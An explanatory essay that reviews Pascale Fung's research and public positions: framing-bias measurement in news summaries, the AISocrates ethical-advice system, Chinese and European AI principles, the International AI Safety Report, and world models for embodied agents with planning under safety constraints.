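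The paper measures bias by emotional wording:

1. Remove every word that also appears in the AllSides summary. A report on a riot may need the word "riot", so the word counts only if the human writers managed without it.
2. Of the words left, keep those that a published word list rates as clearly positive or clearly negative.
3. Add up the list's ratings of how emotionally intense these words are, which it calls arousal.

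The score matched the majority of raters on which summary was more biased in 80% of 50 pairs. But because it is a sum rather than a per-word average, a shorter text tends to score lower regardless of its slant.

Lee and colleagues noticed that headlines show an outlet's slant very clearly, so their model takes the headlines and text of all three articles and writes a neutral headline before the summary. Because each new word depends on the words before it, the neutral headline influences the summary.

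The source articles scored 10.40 for emotional wording, and the headline-first model scored 2.53. Some of this drop is probably just due to length. The same base model scored 2.85 without the headline step, so the step itself adds little. It also seems to make the summaries less faithful, as the score on a question-answering metric of faithfulness fell from 58.50% to 45.95%. In one of the paper's examples, the source article reports that the House Judiciary Committee asked 81 people and organisations for documents about Trump. The headline-first summary is calm in tone but names the House Select Committee on Intelligence instead, which is an intrinsic hallucination. The summary produced without the headline step was worse in another way, because it copied the right-wing outlet's opinion that an earlier investigation had been "a waste of time and taxpayer money".

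Hallucination can also add slant that no source contains. Two multi-article summarisers that had not been trained on neutral summaries scored 7.51 and 8.61 for emotional wording and did worst on faithfulness. One was given a report that Trump had attacked a "phony" BuzzFeed story, and it invented a quotation in which Trump complained that the media were "trying to make it look like the president is trying to hide something". A reader who checked only for loaded adjectives might not realise that the quotation is false.

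Bang, Lee and Fung (2023), in *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss*, then changed the training. Besides learning to write the neutral summary, the model learns to produce the right-wing article from the left-wing one and the reverse. The total loss is

L = L_summary + λ × L_polar

where L_polar is the error on these conversions and λ sets its weight. The idea is that a model that has to convert in both directions will concentrate on what the two sides share. The best version trained on left-right pairs with the largest number of words that appear in only one of the two articles, and it lowered the emotional-wording score from 2.53 to 1.78. With only one direction, the score was 2.33 or 2.47.

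In a small human test of 30 comparisons, raters judged the new summary less biased 16 times and more biased 7 times, with 7 ties. The paper's p-value of 0.019 matches a one-sided calculation that treats the three outcomes as equally likely by chance. Leaving out the ties gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the improvement is plausible but not firmly established.

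Both papers leave open whether calmer wording also removes slant in the choice of facts. The 2023 paper includes headlines about Trump's 2020 visit to a church near the White House. The left-wing headline reported that officers had fired tear gas at "peaceful protesters" to clear the way for a "photo op". The right-wing headline was "Trump Pays Homage To Church Burned In Riots With Bible In Hand". The centrist one was "Tear gas, threats for protesters before Trump visits church", and the AllSides headline mentioned both the visit and the "Dispersal of Protesters".

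The best model wrote "Trump Visits Church Burned in George Floyd Protests." Bang and colleagues present this as a success because "protests" is milder than "riots" and "visits" is milder than "pays homage". But the headline omits the tear gas, which two of the three outlets led with, and keeps the fire, which only the right-wing headline mentioned, so it is in effect the right-wing headline in neutral words.

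The emotional-wording score can't detect this because it covers only the words in the output, so an empty summary would score a perfect zero. The papers also measure overlap with the AllSides text, which should catch some omissions but doesn't show whose facts are missing. In another example, the best model was given three headlines about whether the Democrats would win the 2018 midterms and produced a nearly empty summary, "Midterm elections in the U.S. Election."

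*Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (Lei and Huang, 2025) addresses the choice of facts more directly. Lei and Huang build a graph that links mentions of the same event across the articles, which shows when one outlet has left an event out. They report less bias of both kinds.

Studies of newer models disagree even on the direction of the slant. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, found that summaries from nine LLMs tended to collapse towards the centre. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles and found that about half of the summaries by Llama-3 models leaned right, where a third would be balanced. The small Qwen2.5 models leaned left. Such results depend on what the researchers count as the centre. *The Political Ideology of Large Language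 Models* (2025) argues that because political neutrality is not well defined, bias as a departure from neutrality isn't either. In NeuS, neutral means whatever the AllSides writers wrote. Lee and colleagues accept that no editorial judgment is entirely free of bias and recommend showing an automatic summary together with the original articles.

### Several answers to a moral question

Moral questions have no equivalent of the AllSides summary to use as a target. Bang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Answering Open-ended Ethical Quandary Questions*, object to systems that give a single verdict, such as Delphi, which other researchers had trained to reproduce people's moral judgments. Asked whether to kill one person to save five from a runaway trolley, Delphi answers no. Someone who thinks killing is never acceptable would agree, but a utilitarian would say yes. Norms also differ between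 cultures and change over time, so a single answer presents one contested view as settled. Bang and colleagues prefer a system that sets out several perspectives and leaves the decision, and responsibility for it, to the person. Some moral philosophers had already proposed AI advisers of this kind to point out considerations that a person's own biases might hide.

The data are 1,295 readers' dilemmas and philosophers' replies from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. The system, AISocrates, first gathers candidate principles from a collection of 300,000 rules of thumb, other language models and a handwritten list based on Western and Eastern ethics. It keeps up to three that score as relevant. Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a 178-billion-parameter model, then gets two worked examples and writes an answer based on the first principle. It continues "from a different perspective" with the next principle,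 with its earlier answer still in the prompt.

Raters compared AISocrates's answers with the columnist's on 130 dilemmas without knowing which was which. For each criterion they could choose either answer, both or neither. They credited AISocrates with several perspectives in 62.31% of cases, sound reasoning in 64.61% and coherence in only 43.07%. The columnist's rate for several perspectives was less than five points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 130 cases. AISocrates's main failure is that its answers start from their principle but move further from it with each paragraph.

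A more serious objection is that this format can present unequal positions as equal. AISocrates never weighs one principle against another. In one dilemma, a lecturer asks whether to raise a failing grade for a student who would otherwise lose benefits such as housing and health insurance. The first part of the answer is yes. The second part is that it would be wrong to raise a grade because the student "asked and would pay you", although nobody had mentioned payment. Nothing in the answer helps the lecturer distinguish the real argument from the irrelevant one.

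In another dilemma, someone has seen a colleague secretly filming under a woman's skirt. All three principles that AISocrates selected condemn the filming or favour reporting it, yet the answer twice uses the phrase "a different point", so the format suggests a disagreement that doesn't exist.

Bang and colleagues reply to parts of this, noting that some dilemmas have only one viable answer when analysed and that the system sometimes merges overlapping principles. They want a person to choose the principles in any real use, partly because a harmful principle would produce harmful advice. They also attach a warning to each answer and say that users must judge whether it is true and morally acceptable.

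A human selector could remove the worst principles, but the answer would still list the rest without weighing them against each other. Leaving the weighing to the user is reasonable for the trolley problem, where informed people disagree even after long thought. It is much less helpful for the secret filming, and the answer won't teach users to tell the two kinds of question apart if they can't already. The evaluation doesn't reward making this distinction either, since an answer with one perspective fails the first criterion even when the question warrants only one. By the raters' count, about a third of the columnist's own answers would fail that criterion.

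## Public positions, the international safety report and world models

AISocrates leaves the moral decision to the person who asked for advice. Fung has made a similar argument about AI in general, that people build these systems and so should decide what the systems may do and take responsibility for the results.

In the late 2010s HKUST became the first Asian institution in the Partnership on AI, a non-profit consortium that Amazon, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other technology companies had founded. Fung represented the university. HKUST reported that Fung proposed an Asian alliance for ethical AI at a forum in Berlin and argued that general principles need to become practical guidelines that suit each country's culture and history. Fung also spoke at World Economic Forum events in these years, including one in 2016 on whether robots can be our friends.

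### Chinese and European principles

Fung returned to the subject of culture a few years later. Fung (2021), in *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?*, compared the principles of a Chinese government committee on AI with those of the European Union's expert group. Fung and Etienne (2022), in *Confucius, cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, published the academic version. Both sets of principles promote fairness, privacy, safety and transparency, but they mean different things by these words:

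| | European principles | Chinese principles |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Protect people in specified groups, for example by gender, ethnicity or disability | Upgrade all industries, reduce regional disparities, prevent data monopolies |
| Transparency | A requirement | Something to improve continuously |
| Privacy | Protection from companies and from the state | Protection from companies only |
| Safety | A fallback plan, in case of losing control | Something to improve continuously |

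Fung describes the European principles as limits that protect individuals from known harms, and the Chinese ones as a direction for developers to follow for the good of society. Fung considers the two approaches different but not contradictory, and suggests that countries might benefit from adopting both.

That is hard to accept in the case of privacy. On Fung's reading, a company could give the police unrestricted access to its camera footage under the Chinese principle but not under the European one, so a developer who tried to follow both would in practice follow the European one.

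The cultural explanation is also a bit weak. Fung writes that Chinese citizens readily accept the state's access to their data, and traces this to a Confucian tradition of trusting the heads of state and family. But the same article describes two movements that rejected Confucian values, one in 1919 and the other during the Cultural Revolution, so the tradition has hardly been continuous. High trust in a government doesn't show whether people would accept this access if they could refuse it.

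Fung finds common ground mostly among researchers, who share scientific training wherever they live. Both sets of principles also refer to United Nations development goals such as reducing poverty and inequality.

### Empathy, compassion and control

In the Carnegie Council interview *Can You Code Empathy?* (March 2022), Fung set out a broader view based on a distinction between function and intention. Engineers can build the function of empathy, which is to recognise an emotion and respond suitably. Compassion also involves wanting to empathise, and Fung said that nobody knows how to encode that intention. Fung takes the same view of introspection. A person can come to understand something while meditating alone, but a machine understands nothing while it is idle.

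Fung therefore thinks that a machine that replies warmly has not become attached to its user, though the user may well become attached to it. When Sony tried to discontinue its robotic dog Aibo, elderly owners in Japan begged the company to keep supporting it. Fung thinks a robot companion could reassure an elderly patient, but the patient could also become too attached to it.

The argument about encoding is weaker than it seems, because a trained system could have an ability that nobody knows how to write down. Nobody encodes French grammar into a modern translation program, for example. As Fung explains in the same interview, the program learns from many pairs of translated sentences. The practical conclusion still holds, because warm replies, like those of the group's early chatbots, are not evidence of an intention behind them.

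Fung also described how researchers' sense of responsibility has changed. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Fung worked at BBN on systems that let fighter pilots use weapons by voice command, and the team gave little thought to ethics because the technology seemed so elementary. Fung now says researchers must think about the effects of their work even when they can't predict them accurately. In Fung's view, they should explain a product's limits and possible harms, as a medicine's label lists side effects, and give users a way to turn it off. Fung already considered large language models very powerful in 2022 and said the whole field should work on algorithms that filter and control their output.

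Fung was optimistic about this last task: "We built them. We can control them." Fung regards machines that decide to do harm as science fiction, because agency remains with the people who build and use them.

This combines a moral claim, that people are responsible for what they build, with a technical claim, that they can control it. The two claims need separate support. The moral claim is a strong one, but having built something does not establish that people can control it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim report that Fung advised on, concluded that developers "still understand little about how their general-purpose AI models operate" and that no known method gives strong assurances against harm.

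Fung has said that AI regulation should build on the rules each industry already has. The model case is medicine, where new drugs need approval, doctors need certification, and AI has to fit in with both. For weapons, Fung wanted people to use the Geneva Conventions to work out when a human must be in control and when some automation is acceptable. Internet companies grew before any such rules existed, so governments have had to catch up. China, for example, requires companies to let users turn off recommendations, a rule Fung called "quite extreme" but also cited as proof that an off switch is possible.

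Building on existing rules works best when a product belongs to one industry. A language model that answers medical, legal and financial questions spans several industries, and its developer may not be part of any of them. The interview doesn't cover human extinction, a pause in AI development, or open models, whose weights anyone can download, so it doesn't show Fung's position on any of these.

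### The International AI Safety Report

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to build a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting series of reports. The interim report, from May 2024, lists Fung as one of 26 Senior Advisers and notes that Fung contributed before taking up a role at Meta. The first full report, from January 2025, includes the same note. The second, from February 2026, lists 24 Senior Advisers, and Fung is not among them (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Several other advisers from the 2024 list, such as Percy Liang and Dawn Song, are also missing, so Fung's absence is no reason to infer a disagreement.

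Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair picks the Senior Advisers, who give "direction, advice, and support" to the writers. The government of each country at the summit nominates one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, and the United Nations adds one more. The panel comments on drafts, and the chair tries to get its members to agree. If they don't agree, the chair decides, and members who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

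The rules don't offer Senior Advisers this option, so the list would not show whether an adviser disagreed with any part of the report. According to its disclaimer, the interim report does not represent the views of any particular person in the writing or advisory groups. By 2026 the advisers' task was to review a full draft, and the writers used their comments "where appropriate".

The listing shows that Fung took part, but not where Fung stands on the questions that divided the experts. One was whether society might lose control of future AI systems. The interim report records broad agreement that the systems of the time could not cause this, and disagreement about how plausible it was for later ones. The listing also doesn't show a position on pauses or open models, because the first full report makes no policy recommendations, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety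 Report 2025* (2025).

It is tempting to connect Fung with the interim report's section on reducing hallucination, but the list of contributors doesn't match advisers to sections.

### Agents with bodies

At Meta, Fung's work moved from text to systems that act. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) describes a research programme on agents that have some kind of body. An agent here is a system that works out for itself what steps a task needs. A system can choose its own steps without being responsible for them, so this use of the term need not conflict with Fung's statement in 2022 that machines have no agency.

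The body can be virtual, such as an avatar that offers emotional support or plays a character in a game. It can also be a robot or a wearable device, such as glasses with a camera and microphone that guide someone through a recipe. Fung and colleagues argue that all three kinds need a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action.

A robot that has to put a cup on a shelf can use such a model to plan:

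1. An encoder E turns the current camera image *x* into a list of numbers that represents the scene, and does the same with an image of the goal.
2. A predictor P estimates what the scene's representation will be after a sequence of actions a_1 to a_T.
3. A cost function scores the predicted result. A simple one is the distance to the goal, |P(E(x), a_1, …, a_T) − E(goal)|, added up over all the numbers in the list.
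4. The planner looks for the sequence with the lowest cost, carries out only the first action, takes a new image and plans again.

Planning again from a new image after every action lets the system correct its prediction errors before they accumulate. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a 50-step prediction is entirely right only about 61% of the time.

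The predictor works with representations because predicting every pixel of a future video takes a lot of computation, and most pixels are irrelevant to the task. Fung and colleagues acknowledge that this is useful only if the representation captures cause and effect. They also separate two levels of planning. At the lower level, the model directs the movement of a robot's hand fewer than 20 times a second, and faster conventional controllers turn each command into forces at the joints. At the higher level, one action might be "insert the battery", which takes seconds or minutes.

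For the higher level, the paper reports results from WorldPrediction, a benchmark the team devised. In one task, a model sees the situation before and after an action and has to pick the video of that action. In the other, it has to pick the right sequence of actions. The designers included "action equivalents" to stop a model from succeeding through visual similarity alone. The best models scored 57% on the first task and 38% on the second, while people were nearly perfect.

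These scores show that the models of 2025 were poor at this kind of planning, but whether a world model of the proposed kind would do better has to be tested separately. Fung and colleagues also claim more broadly that models trained to predict the next word or pixel miss "the essential information for reasoning and planning tasks".

Results in mathematics count against this as a claim about reasoning in general. Language models had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions by the time of the February 2026 report. Bengio and colleagues also describe particularly large gains on complex reasoning tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models generate intermediate steps before answering.

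The narrower claim about physical action remains open. A computer can check each step of a proof, and a failed attempt wastes only time, but a robot that drops and breaks a glass can't try again with it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed reasoning about physical space among the weaknesses of leading systems.

### Modelling the user

Fung and colleagues also want agents to have a mental world model, a representation of what the user believes, wants, intends and feels. If someone looks for their keys in the wrong drawer, an agent that knows where the keys are should infer the mistaken belief and predict where the person will look next. The group's early chatbots only had to recognise an emotion, but an agent with a mental world model would also predict how a message will make the user feel and choose its words accordingly, an ability that would also help an agent sell things.

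The paper names privacy as a major risk. Smart glasses can record whatever their wearer sees and hears, and a home robot learns a household's routines. One suggestion is to process audio on the device, which the paper says resolves users' privacy concerns. That may keep recordings off a company's servers, but it doesn't protect other people in the room who never agreed to be recorded. The agents would also need a long-term memory of their users, and a stored record of someone's goals and emotions is more sensitive than most recordings.

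The other main risk is anthropomorphism, treating the agent as if it were a person. Fung and colleagues warn that users who trust an embodied agent more may be more likely to believe its hallucinations and biases. Yet they list greater trust as one purpose of giving an agent a body. A friendlier appearance doesn't make an agent more reliable, and extra trust is only a benefit if reliability has increased to match.

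### AMI Labs and safety guardrails

Fung is now a co-founder of AMI Labs, a Paris company that develops world models. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* dates the company's launch to January 2026, while Fortune (2026) dates it to March and reports that it raised roughly $1 billion. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, is the best-known founder and has spoken widely about the company, but his opinions on language models and open source are not evidence of Fung's.

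Fung seems to focus partly on the user. The abstract of Fung's AI Week talk, *Towards AI that understands the Real World*, proposes modelling people's intentions, attention and goals as well as the physical world, while the company's public statement concentrates on data from cameras and other sensors.

AMI Labs claims in that statement that its models will let a system predict the consequences of its actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails". A standard way to write such a plan is to choose the actions a_1 to a_T that

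minimise C(ŝ_T), subject to h(ŝ_t) ≤ 0 at every step t

where ŝ_t is the predicted situation after *t* steps, C is the cost, and h is above zero whenever a situation breaks a safety rule. This has a real advantage over a model that simply produces an action. The rule is separate from the rest of the system, so engineers can read it, test it and change it without retraining the predictor.

But the rule applies to ŝ_t, the predicted situation, not to what actually happens. Suppose a kitchen robot carrying a hot pan must keep it at least half a metre from any person. If the model predicts that a toddler will stand still, the plan passes the check, but the toddler may then walk into the robot's path. And if the rule mentions people but not curtains, the robot can follow it and still set the curtains on fire.

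The company's method could make the first kind of failure more likely. Its models learn to ignore unpredictable details, which makes sense for leaves flickering outside a window. But a toddler's next step is also unpredictable, and the rule depends on it. A model could predict a range of possible movements so that the robot can keep clear of all of them, but the robot would then move more slowly. The rule also needs some way to read distances from the model's internal representation, and if that reading is learned, it can be wrong too.

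Searching for the best plan can make rare errors matter more. If the robot compares 1,000 plans, 50 of them dangerous, and the model recognises 98% of the dangerous ones, one dangerous plan passes along with the 950 safe ones. A robot that picked at random would choose the dangerous plan about once in 950 attempts. But if that plan is the quickest because it cuts across the toddler's path, a planner that minimises time will always choose it. Replanning after each step gives the robot a chance to detect the danger, provided that it isn't already too close to the toddler to stop.

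The statement describes an approach but gives no test results. A good test would count how often a system breaks a rule after predicting that it wouldn't, especially in situations unlike its training data. People would also need to look for harms that none of the rules mention, since a system can cause those without breaking any rule.
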